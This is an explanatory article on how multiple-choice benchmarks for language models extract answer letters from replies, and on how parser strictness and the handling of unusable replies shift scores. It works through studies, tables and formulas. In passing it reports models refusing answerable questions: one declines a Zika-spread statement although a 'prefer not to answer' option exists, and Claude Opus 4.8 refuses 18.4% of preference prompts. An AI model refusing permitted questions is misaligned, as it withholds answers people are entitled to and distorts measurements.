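# When language models fail to return a single answer letter, and what this does to multiple-choice benchmark scores

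## How a reply becomes a score on a multiple-choice benchmark

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question has several possible answers, each labelled, usually with a capital letter (the option letter), and an answer key lists the correct letter for each question. The model's score is the percentage of questions on which its choice matches the key. MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, is probably the best known of these benchmarks. GPQA has graduate-level science questions in the same format. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards use them to rank models.

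Multiple-choice questions are attractive for benchmarks because grading them requires no judgement, only a comparison between the chosen letter and the answer key. But a language model replies in text, so a second program has to extract a letter from the reply. Some replies contain no letter that this program can use, and many scoring scripts count them as wrong answers. The score then depends on both what the model knows and whether it followed the format instruction.

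An older method, log-likelihood scoring, avoids the problem because it doesn't use a written reply. The script looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option letter, or to each option's full text, and takes the most probable one as the answer. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, this suited models fresh from their initial training, which could not always answer in a clean format. Since about 2024, the standard for chat models, which have had further training, has been to let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it.

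### From prompt to percentage

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the facts about Swahili and English that early reading instruction relies on. One question asks how many consonant sounds the letters *dh* stand for in the Swahili word *fedha*. The correct answer is A, "one single sound". The other options are three sounds (B), two (C) and none (D).

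The script first builds a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. It contains the question, the options and an instruction on how to reply. Here the instruction is: "Only provide the letter for your answer. Stop exactly after the letter." In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) also asked for the letter and told their models not to add "any other text at all".

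Many benchmarks let the model reason before it answers. The prompt in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), for example, instructs the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)". Allowing this reasoning changes scores even before the reply is parsed. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models under both kinds of instruction. Average accuracy on MMLU was 59.4% when the models had to reply with only the answer line and 62.0% when they could reason first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the figures were 38.0% and 44.3%.

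The reply then goes to the parser, the program that extracts the chosen option. Most parsers use regular expressions, which are text patterns. One pattern from *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning about images, is `option\s+(?P<value>[A-D])\b`. It matches the word "option" followed by at least one space and a letter from A to D with no other letter attached, and it stores that letter.

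The script then compares the extracted answer with the key. *SpatialViz-Bench* counts a reply as correct only if the extraction yields exactly one option letter and that letter matches the key. Finally, the script divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions to get the score.

The result of that division depends on how the benchmark treats replies from which the parser extracted no answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts them as incorrect in its ordinary accuracy figures, a rule called strict scoring. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding, skips these questions and marks them unevaluated. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), in which models review computer-checked mathematics, keeps the failures in the denominator of accuracy but drops them from precision and recall, two other measures of the same judgements. A reader who sees only the final percentage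 can't tell which rule produced it.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose the *fedha* question draws five different replies, and two parsers read each of them.

The strict parser uses the rule from *LeanReviewBench*, which accepts a reply only if it consists of the label alone, ignoring surrounding spaces. (The labels there are words, but the same rule works for letters.) The loose parser uses the rule from *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026). It first searches for statements such as "The correct answer is B". If it finds none, it counts the option letters that stand alone in the text and takes the most frequent, or records no answer if there is a tie.

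| Reply | Strict parser | Loose parser | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, correct | A, correct | A, correct |
| A. Swahili writes this consonant with two letters. | nothing | A, correct | A, correct |
| One single sound. | nothing | nothing | A, correct |
| A or C | nothing | nothing (tie) | no single choice |
| Swahili spelling uses some pairs of letters to | nothing | nothing | no answer yet |

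If these were the replies to a five-question test and every "nothing" counted as wrong, the score would be 20% with the strict parser and 40% with the loose one. A human grader would give 60%.

The loose parser handles the letter with an explanation well, but partly by luck. If the explanation had mentioned "the letters d and h", a case-insensitive parser would have counted the "d" as the answer D. The English article "A" can cause a similar error. If a model replied "A pair of sounds", meaning option C, the loose parser would find a lone capital A and mark the wrong answer correct.

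Both parsers fail on "One single sound", although the model's choice is clear to a reader. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. When asked to pick the current US president from a list, the model replied with a full sentence naming Donald Trump but gave no letter. To avoid penalizing such replies, they used an LLM judge, a second language model (here GPT-4o-mini), to match each reply to an option.

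The score for "A or C" depends on which letter the parser picks. The rule in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, takes the first valid capital letter that stands alone, so it would record A and give credit. The fallback rule in *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of audio models, scans backwards and would record C. Taking the last letter makes some sense because a model may change its answer while reasoning, but it also means that a reply such as "A, not C" is recorded as C.

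A short script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, is looser than any of these. It checks whether the correct letter appears anywhere in the reply, so "A or C" passes if either letter is correct. Khatun and Brown reproduce a reply in which the model repeated all four options with a comment on each and never chose one. That reply would also pass, and a model that answered every question this way could score 100% on the benchmark.

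The last reply breaks off before giving an answer, typically because the model has hit a length limit (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues set theirs at 2,048 tokens, or word fragments). A loose parser can still extract a letter from such a reply, even though there is no answer to recover. If the reply had broken off after "Option C looks tempting, but", the letter count would have produced C, which would have been recorded as an ordinary wrong answer.

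Loose parsers can also treat models differently. *AgentVQA* occasionally adapted its parsing patterns to the habits of specific models. This is a sensible way to fix parsing failures, but the parser works less well for a model whose habits nobody noticed.

### Broken format, failed parse, false comparison

Okite and colleagues introduced the term delivery failure for a reply that does not give a parseable answer in the requested format, regardless of whether the model knows the answer. They assign each question a 1 if this happens and a 0 otherwise. The average of these values over a benchmark is the failure rate, and one minus the failure rate is the delivery rate.

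The definition treats "parseable" and "in the requested format" as the same thing, but a reply can be parseable without being in the requested format. The prompts in *Hearing is Believing?* required the letter inside a `\boxed{}` command, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. In one run, the model Audio-Flamingo-3 broke this format in all 1,319 of its replies by writing a bare letter, but the fallback rule read every one, so the parse failure rate was 0%.

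A parse failure occurs when a particular parser finds no option in a reply, so the same reply can be a parse failure for one parser but not for another. Neither parser in the table finds an option in "One single sound", but an LLM judge would. A claim that a model "failed to answer 5% of the questions" therefore means little unless readers know which parser was used.

A matching error happens later, when the parser has extracted an answer but the script compares it with the key incorrectly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show an example from a mathematics test where the key was 45. Falcon-3 7B ended its reply with "Final answer:", as instructed, followed by 45 in a typeset box. The parser found the answer, but the comparison failed because of the box. Their parser takes everything after "Final answer:", and a multiple-choice answer must match the key exactly, so a reply ending in "Final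 answer: A) one single sound" seems vulnerable to the same error.

These errors can affect scores much more than the parse failures people usually check for. On the multiple-choice tests in that study, pattern-based scoring gave Qwen-3 32B an accuracy 23.8 percentage points lower than an LLM judge did. Matching errors accounted for 23.3 of those points and parse failures for 0.5, so a team that monitored only parse failures would have missed nearly all of the gap.

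A parser can also extract the wrong thing, as with the half-finished sentence about option C. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports an audit of a rule that took the last number in a reply as the model's rating. One model sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, and on 25 of 2,400 trials the rule picked up a stray number from the explanation. Fourteen of these numbers fell inside the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught them. Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 outputs of their own parser by hand and found that it was wrong in 7 of the 728 cases where it reported no answer, and in 86 of the 1,081 where it reported a letter. Their models were small ones from 2023 with messy replies, so these rates won't transfer to current systems, but an extracted letter may still differ from the model's answer.

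### Delivery rate times conditional accuracy

Leave matching and extraction errors aside, and strict scoring follows a simple identity. Let a benchmark have $N$ questions. The parser gets an answer from $D$ of the replies, and $C$ of those answers are correct. Then

$$\frac{C}{N} = \frac{D}{N} \times \frac{C}{D}.$$

The left side is the strict score. On the right, $D/N$ is the delivery rate, and $C/D$ is the conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers among the replies that the parser could read. If a model gives a readable answer to 90% of 1,000 questions, and 80% of those answers are correct, it has 720 right answers and a score of 72%. Another model that gives a readable answer every time and is right 72% of the time gets the same score.

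It's tempting to treat the 80% as the model's real knowledge, with the format problem removed. That works only if the lost replies resemble the rest. Write $d$ for the delivery rate, $a$ for conditional accuracy, and $b$ for the accuracy that the model would have had on the lost questions if its answers had got through. Its accuracy on the full set would then be

$$d\,a + (1-d)\,b,$$

which equals $a$ only when $b = a$ (or when nothing is lost). With $b$ at 80% the full figure is 80%. If the model tends to lose its replies on hard questions, and $b$ is 20%, the full figure is 74%. Nobody observes $b$ directly, which is why some scorers report bounds instead of a single number.

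Lelièvre and colleagues come close to measuring how leaving out unreadable replies biases accuracy, because they sent every reply that their patterns could not read to an LLM judge. Most of their models did not need the judge, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. On the English test, the patterns read 103 of its 137 answers, and 95 of those were correct. Its conditional accuracy, which counts only the answers that were read, was 92.2%. Strict scoring, which counts unread answers as wrong, would have given 69.3%. The judge recovered the other 34 answers, all of them correct, which raised accuracy to 94.2%. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the patterns read 97 answers, of which 52 (53.6%) were correct. Only 15 of the 40 answers that the judge recovered were correct, so accuracy fell to 48.9%. Conditional accuracy was therefore slightly too low for Claude and too high for Qwen, even though both models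 took the same test and were scored with the same parser.

Advocates of strict scoring count an unusable reply as wrong because they consider following the instruction part of the task. Advocates of tolerant extraction want the scorer to use looser patterns or an LLM judge to identify the option the reply indicates. Others treat unusable replies as missing data and think a benchmark should report how many there are and how much they could change the result. Some researchers prefer not to rely on a freely written letter, and instead read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities (first-token scoring) or restrict its output to the permitted letters (constrained decoding).

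## How often models fail to return a usable letter, and why

In late 2023, small open models, which anyone can download and run, often gave something else when asked for a single letter. Khatun and Brown tested 26 of them, ranging in size from 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model judged whether 885 statements were true. The statements ranged from plain facts to conspiracy theories, stereotypes and claims about fictional characters, and each appeared in five wordings. The options were always "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", so even a model trained to avoid a subject had a suitable letter to give. The ten base models, which have learned only to continue text, also got eight solved examples in the prompt.

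Six models mostly produced "Bad Output", Khatun and Brown's term for a reply in which their parser found no choice. One such reply just repeated the instruction to supply only the letter. Base models tended to ignore the question and write more examples in the style of the prompt. Some replies were refusals. One model, when asked about the spread of the Zika virus, replied that a direct answer would go against ethical standards, although "Prefer not to answer" was one of the choices.

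Another 13 models did return a letter, but it was nearly always A, which originally stood for "Yes", the right answer for only about 5% of the statements. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 still picked A regardless of what it stood for. A parser can read all of these replies, so the delivery rate is high even though the answers are useless.

The study's best-known figure, that 65% of the models "do not understand the task", is based on the probabilities each model gave to A, B, C and D as its first token, not on how often its written replies failed. For 17 of the 26 models, these probabilities added up to roughly zero. One of the 17, Zephyr 7B, still wrote usable answers with little or no bad output, while Llama 2 7B, which was not among the 17, wrote mostly bad output. All 26 models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have long since replaced them, so these counts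 do not describe current models.

### Rates in 2026

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) sorted every reply from eight models by type. The study was about the models' apparent preferences, such as those about being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Some prompts asked the model to choose between two described situations. Others asked at what point on a scale it would stop collecting points, or at what rate it would trade one outcome for another. None was an exam question with lettered options, so the rates show how well models keep to an answer format in general. The table's percentages are out of the 1,425 replies from each model that needed a parseable answer.

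| Model | Valid | Refusal | Deflection or hedge | Malformed | Error | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
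| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 54.3 | 5.8 | 32.4 |

The last column overlaps with the others because a reply that hits the length limit may still contain a readable answer. Five of the eight models gave valid answers more than 97% of the time. The two Llama-based models are from 2024, but Claude Opus 4.8 is a recent model from a leading developer, so its low figure probably has more to do with the subject than with trouble following a format.

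*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill and found almost no parse failures in the strongest models. In one task, a group must choose an apartment, but some of their preferences are unknown. The model must decide whether to choose now, ask a question, or propose loosening a requirement that no apartment meets. It replies in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. GPT-6 Astra had one parse failure in 4,320 replies in the main test and none in 6,480 replies in a comparison of three ways of specifying the output.

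Part of that study closely resembled an ordinary multiple-choice test. The model received four candidate answers and had to return a JSON object containing A, B, C or D. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each returned a valid letter on all 1,080 questions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) gave 15 models statistics exams and asked for an answer together with an explanation. Two older commercial models left some of the 73 multiple-choice questions without any response: Gemini 2.0 left 15 (20.5%) and GPT-5 left three. The other 13 models left none. McGee and colleagues attribute the blanks to content filters or to errors in the API, the connection through which a script queries the model. In such cases, the model may never have had the chance to follow the format or break it. The accuracy figures still count the blanks as wrong.

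### Causes of failure

Small models fail more often, but size explains less than one might expect. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2026), Lim and Lim gave 20 open chat models questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and told them to "respond with only the letter". In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of MMLU-Pro replies that consisted of a permitted letter was between 6% and 14% for the three smallest models, which have up to 3 billion parameters, 84.7% at 7 billion and 97.0% at 14 billion.

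The Llama models show nearly the reverse. The versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters returned a permitted letter about 90% of the time, but the 8-billion version did so only 15.0% of the time, and the two 70-billion versions 32.2% and 16.2%. (Lim and Lim ran the largest models on only 5% of the questions.) Three successive releases of Mistral 7B improved from 24.8% to 34.4% and then 69.3%. Since those releases are all the same size, the difference must come from how Mistral trained them.

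Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B started from the same base weights, the parameters left by the initial training, and differ only in the training that followed. In Hung's test, one gave valid answers 37.1% of the time and the other 91.1%.

Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 91.1% there, returned a permitted letter only 32.2% of the time in Lim and Lim's tests. The tasks were different, and Lim and Lim had compressed all their models to 4-bit precision to save memory. Whatever caused the gap, how often a model returns a permitted letter in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

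It is easy to leave out the chat template when running an open model. A chat model is trained on text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and the template adds these markers to the prompt. Without them, the model receives plain text and may continue it instead of replying. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had models sort threats to 5G phone networks into six named categories, both with and without the template wherever one existed. The invalid outputs included empty replies, text resembling code and labels outside the permitted set. The token sampling method also affected how many outputs were valid.

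Length limits matter more now that many models reason at length before they answer. The reasoning often counts towards the limit even when the user can't see it, so a model can reach the limit before it returns any visible text. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 360 tasks with two different limits. With 2,048 tokens, 55 replies hit the limit and 50 contained no visible text. With 3,072 tokens, 23 hit the limit and 21 contained no visible text, and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.8%.

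Models run out of tokens most often on large problems. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ran out of tokens on 185 of 8,640 tasks. Only one of these was among the 2,880 smallest problems, and 149 were among the 2,880 largest. Excluding these replies when calculating accuracy therefore gives too much weight to small problems.

A higher token limit doesn't always help. Hermes 3 hit the limit in 32.4% of its replies, but when Hung examined cut-off replies in a pilot, they had already gone off task, so more tokens might only have produced more irrelevant text.

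Refusals depend heavily on a question's subject and wording. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of Hung's prompts, even though it had passed a preliminary screen meant to exclude models that refuse too often. Across all eight models, when the prompt asked for a rate of exchange between two outcomes, 8.6% of replies were refusals and only 71.9% were valid, compared with 92.3% valid when the prompt used a scale described in words. Most exam questions give a model much less reason to refuse, so these rates shouldn't be applied to MMLU. But they show that a model can follow formats well and still often fail to return a usable answer on a sensitive subject.

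A model may also discuss the options without choosing one. In the statistics exams, GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 14 of the 73 questions (19.2%) and Claude 3.7 on 12, while Grok 4.3 always chose an answer. Declining was sometimes reasonable, because a third of the questions depended on an image and a few in the high-school exam needed the result of an earlier question that the prompt did not include. GPT-5 was right on 49 of the 56 questions where it chose an answer. McGee and colleagues scored its other replies as wrong.

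The last cause is habit. Chat models learn to be helpful in conversation, which often means opening with a polite phrase or adding an explanation, and this conflicts with a request for only a letter. Extra context in the prompt, such as the user's preferences, could strengthen this tendency. Models also have formatting habits, such as the typeset box that spoiled a correct answer in the 36-model study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

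How often a formatting habit causes a failure depends on the parser. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro put 501 of its 540 first replies inside a code fence, the marks that chat interfaces use to display a block of code. The parser accepted only bare JSON, so it rejected all 501, or 93% of the replies. In the main test, a parser that allowed code fences read all 4,320 of Gemini's replies.

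Sometimes replies fail because the prompt doesn't make clear where the answer belongs. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to loosen a requirement in all 720 tasks that called for it. All of these replies could be parsed, but none passed the full check, because the resulting choice was missing from the field where the checker looked for it. The original prompt had not made clear that the choice belonged there. Once the prompt spelled out the fields, the share of Astra's replies that passed the full check, across all types of task, rose from 50.8% to 94.4%.

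### Letters, numerals and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim also kept the questions and answers the same but labelled the options with letters, ordinary numerals or Roman numerals, and changed the instruction to match. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the correct label. Average accuracy on MMLU was 42.2% with letters, 63.1% with ordinary numerals and 32.6% with Roman numerals. The smaller Phi-3 model scored 0.03% with letters and 64.4% with ordinary numerals.

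Using letters instead of numerals as labels might affect which option a model picks, even though it doesn't change what the model knows. The lower scores could therefore reflect wrong choices as well as failures to return a usable label. The share of permitted labels helps separate the two. On MMLU-Pro, it averaged 51.2% for letters, 98.8% for numerals and 44.1% for Roman numerals. Dividing a model's accuracy by this share gives its conditional accuracy, or a close approximation. The table does this for five of the models, with all figures in percent.

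| Model | Letters: permitted | Letters: accuracy | Letters: conditional | Numerals: permitted | Numerals: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.1 | 3.9 | 55.7 | 100.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 8.4 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 69.3 | 27.0 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 99.9 | 41.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 96.3 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 99.6 | 44.9 |

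Nearly all of the loss with letters comes from models failing to return a usable letter. If letters led the models to choose worse answers, conditional accuracy should be lower with letters than with numerals, but it was higher for 17 of the 18 models with consistent figures. The exception was the smallest OLMo-2 model. The two Phi-3 models are excluded because their published figures contradict each other.

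The 55.8% for Llama 3.1 8B is not a better estimate of its knowledge, however. With numerals, almost every reply was usable and the model got 39.4% right. If its accuracy on the full set would have been the same with letters, then its accuracy on the lost 85% of questions would have been

$$b = \frac{39.4 - 8.4}{0.85} \approx 36\%,$$

well below the 55.8% on the questions where it did return a letter. The model seems to have followed the format more often on questions it found easy. This is only a rough estimate. The same calculation for Qwen 2.5 7B gives about 1%, which is worse than guessing, so letters must have slightly improved that model's choices.

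In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Models could then only guess, and a model that always returned one of the four labels would score about 25% on MMLU. The average score was 23.3% with numerals, but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Bad guesses alone can't put a model that far below chance, so these scores also suggest that models often failed to return a usable label.

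Most of the unusable replies were numerals. Counting numerals as permitted when the prompt asked for letters would have raised the rate of permitted replies from 7.1% to 96.9% for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 15.0% to 91.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A 3 could mean the third option, C, but many exam questions have numbers as answers, so it could also be the text of another option. Lim and Lim counted only the form of these replies, so it's unclear how many were correct.

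Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. The average share of permitted letters rose from 51.2% to 58.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B improved to 79.1%, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 84.7% to 74.4%.

### Where the problem is rare and where it is large

The strongest current models rarely fail if the prompt specifies the format clearly, the parser accepts common variations and the length limit leaves room for reasoning. The five best models in Hung's test failed at most 1.5% of the time, and three of them (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) are open. If a model this strong fails on 10% of ordinary exam questions, the scoring script is the first thing to check. Empty replies suggest a length limit or an API error, and many rejected replies with the same layout suggest a parser that is too strict.

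There is less direct evidence about prompts that ask for only a letter, because the newest models in these studies mostly answered in JSON or in formats designed for other purposes. A model that can fill in several JSON fields correctly can presumably also write one letter. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's unreadable replies in the test by Lelièvre and colleagues were to a prompt that asked for the letter alone, so this may not always hold.

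Half or more of the replies from small and older open models may be unusable. These models are cheap to run and still appear in many research papers, often in the same table as much stronger ones. Model size is a poor guide to the risk, since Llama 3.2 1B returned permitted letters far more often than Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers who use small or older open models need to measure how often each one returns a usable letter on their chosen benchmark.

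## The view that an unusable reply is a wrong answer

One reason for strict scoring is that a model's reply often goes to another program. Software that sorts customer emails into four queues, for example, needs one of four labels and can't use a paragraph about the email. A model that identifies the right queue but doesn't name it in the expected form has failed at this task.

The instruction is also easy to follow, and the model receives it in advance. *Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding relevant facts in a user's earlier conversations. Its multiple-choice questions asked which of four replies would suit that user. The prompt told the model to return only (a), (b), (c) or (d), with no explanation, and to guess if it did not know. It ended with a warning that if the output did not exactly match one of these, "your answer will be considered incorrect".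 Read literally, the rule would fail even a "c" without brackets.

A benchmark can mark unusable replies wrong and still let the model reason before answering. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) reports that free text before the answer makes the answer harder to extract. The prompt in EvalScope's *MMLU-Pro* guide addresses this by requiring a last line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]", which the parser can look for.

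Strict scoring is also cheap and repeatable, because a text pattern costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result on the same replies every time. LLM judges cost money, and benchmark operators replace them. For example, a new version of Artificial Analysis's long-document test has a new judge model, a new grading prompt and 16 corrected answer keys. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores from this version are not directly comparable with scores from the old one.

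Finally, a strict parser can't credit a vague reply with the correct answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, a user asks for evidence-based practices to explore when making healthcare decisions. The correct option recommends systematic reviews of clinical trials, and another recommends making decisions jointly with patients. Suppose a model replied, "Look at what the research supports and talk it through with your doctor." A judge could match that to either option, and a judge that had seen the answer key might be more likely to choose the correct one. Strict scoring gives the reply no credit, and the model could have avoided this by picking a letter.

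Zhang and colleagues chose their strict prompt partly to make results directly comparable, but using the same rule for everyone is not quite enough. On their smallest test, with 589 questions, their retrieval method scored 63.5% and giving the model the user's whole history scored 61.3%, a difference of 13 questions. If including the full history caused 13 more format errors, strict scoring would produce the same gap even if the model chose equally well with both methods.

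### What scripts do with a missing answer

Giving unusable replies zero credit is the simplest convention to program. The scoring function in context-bench's *Multiple Choice* documentation returns 1 if the extracted letter matches the key and 0 otherwise, including when the response is empty. A code example in *Custom Metrics and Filters*, a guide to the widely used open-source benchmarking tool lm-evaluation-harness, turns a failed extraction into an empty string, which can't match any answer.

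*MMLU-Pro* (2024), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes a script that instead picked an option at random if two searches for an answer letter failed. It searched first for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. *Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, chigkim's modified version of the script for models running on a user's own computer, keeps this rule but counts the random guesses and how many were correct. It also prints an adjusted score that removes the guesses from both the correct answers and the total, so a user can compare random guessing with exclusion on the same run.

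Some scripts give the model another attempt. The current instructions in TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro* code repository include options to rerun questions where the model gave no answer or reached its token limit. Another option retries wrong answers, which is far more lenient because the script must use the answer key to decide when to retry. With two retries, a model guessing at random among ten options would choose the correct one at least once 27% of the time.

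Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times if the API fails, but otherwise counts the model's first attempt. This separates unusable replies from missing ones, a distinction McGee and colleagues did not make when they scored statistics exams. Artificial Analysis also aims not to penalize replies that follow its instructions in an unexpected way, so its parser is meant to accept more than exact matches.

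The table gives the expected score, in percent, under each convention for the earlier model that gives 900 readable answers to 1,000 questions, 720 of them right. The retry score is based on the assumption that the model is as likely as before to return a readable answer and to be correct.

| Treatment of the 100 unusable replies | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Zero credit | 72.0 | 72.0 |
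| Random guess | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| One retry, then zero credit | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Exclusion | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The retry figure is optimistic because a model that refused a question or ran out of tokens will often do so again. In the worst case, the score stays at 72%. Excluding unusable replies measures accuracy only on the questions that got a usable reply, which can bias the score.

In general, with $d$ and $a$ again standing for delivery rate and conditional accuracy, random guessing among $k$ options raises the score from $da$ to

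$$da + \frac{1-d}{k}.$$

The added term doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, whereas exclusion adds $(1-d)a$, which is larger for stronger models. If the model in the example were right on only 30% of its readable replies, it would score 27% with zero credit, 29.5% with random guessing on four options and 30% with exclusion. For a weak model on a four-option test, random guessing therefore raises the score nearly as much as exclusion does.

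Random guessing also hides complete failure. A model that never returned a readable answer would score about 11% on MMLU-Pro, because 83% of the questions have ten options and the rest have fewer. The lowest score in Wang and colleagues' main results table is 15.9%, for Gemma 2B. A reader who saw 11% would probably conclude that the model knew nothing, but one who saw zero might suspect a problem with the format.

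Guessing also makes the score partly a matter of luck. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA with four options, a 10% failure rate means about 20 guesses, and luck would typically move the score by about one percentage point. At the same failure rate on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, the effect would be less than a tenth of a point.

Even tenths of a point can matter at the top of a leaderboard. In Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) results, Claude Opus 5 is second with 91.59% and Claude Fable 5 is third with 91.50%. If 1% of one model's replies had been unusable, replacing them with random guesses instead of marking them wrong would have raised its score by about 0.1 points, more than the gap between the two models. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

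### Zero out of 200

Strict scoring depends on a parser that recognizes what the prompt asked for. In 2024, lm-evaluation-harness contributor RawthiL reported in *fixed mmlu generative response extraction* that the tool's filter for written MMLU answers was so strict that many models scored zero. The proposed fix would recover "(B)" from replies such as "Correct answer is (B)" and from "(B)" followed by a line break. Few defenders of strict scoring would count an added line break as a failure to follow instructions.

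Strict scoring causes a more serious problem when researchers use it to measure what a model has learned. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) studied whether fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could teach small models to follow a written reasoning procedure. The training set had 353 worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.7, each ending with a line that began "ANSWER:". The test had 200 tasks on skills such as spotting logical fallacies and reasoning about space. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a relevant procedure in the prompt and once without.

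Most tasks asked for yes or no, a single word or a ranking instead of an option letter, but the scoring worked much as it does on a multiple-choice test. For 167 tasks, a parser looked for the ANSWER line and failed any reply without it. An LLM judge graded the other 33, which called for free-form answers.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0 out of 200 both with and without the procedure. In spot checks, Strozzi found replies whose step-by-step reasoning reached the correct answer but which did not reliably end with the required line. Strozzi then had the judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, grade every task. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed under both methods.

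| Qwen3.5-4B | Original scoring, no procedure | Original scoring, with procedure | Judge only, no procedure | Judge only, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.5 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 |
| Gain in points | 83.5 | 88.0 | 7.0 | 14.5 |

When scored by the judge, the model was already good before the few hundred examples and somewhat better after them. The original scoring made it seem to go from useless to good.

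The original gain mixes several effects. The model learned to write the ANSWER line, which every training example included. It may also have reasoned more reliably because it was working towards a structured reply, and it may have learned to use the procedure, which was what Strozzi wanted to measure. Comparing strict scores before and after training can't separate these effects, because a model that improved only its last line could show the same rise as one that learned to reason.

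Strozzi lists three ways to get a fair starting point: write a prompt that reliably gets the required line from the model before fine-tuning, use a scorer that tolerates other formats, or test only on free-form tasks. Strozzi chose the second, with a judge as the scorer. The judge graded the fine-tuned models' existing replies, but Strozzi generated new replies for the models before fine-tuning, so the scorer was not the only thing that changed between the 0% and 85% results.

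The missing ANSWER line also can't fully explain the score of zero. The original method already sent the 33 free-form tasks to the judge, and a model that passes 85% of tasks overall should have passed many of them, so something else must have gone wrong on those tasks in the first run. Still, the other 167 of the 200 tasks depended on the ANSWER line, so the original score could not have been a fair measure of the model's reasoning.

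The judge's scores give some evidence that the model learned more than a format. If fine-tuning had taught only the ANSWER line, it should have helped about equally with and without the procedure, but the gain was 7.5 points larger with it. The gain was also larger with the procedure when Strozzi used GPT-5.4 as a second judge. However, Strozzi trained each model only once and did not fine-tune on ordinary Opus solutions, so it's unclear whether what the model learned was specific to procedures.

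The parser also lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Strozzi used as a reference without fine-tuning it. With the procedure, Haiku scored 80.0% under the original method, eight points below the fine-tuned Qwen model. When the judge graded every reply, both scored 98.5%, so Qwen's apparent lead came from its fine-tuning on the answer format.

### What a strict score can support

Defenders of strict scoring can accept all of this and still say that the zero was correct. A program that reads the ANSWER line would have received almost nothing usable from the untrained model, however well the model reasoned. After fine-tuning, the same program would have worked most of the time. The large gain is therefore real for a company choosing a model to use with that program, since the untrained model would not have worked in its product despite the judge's score of 85%.

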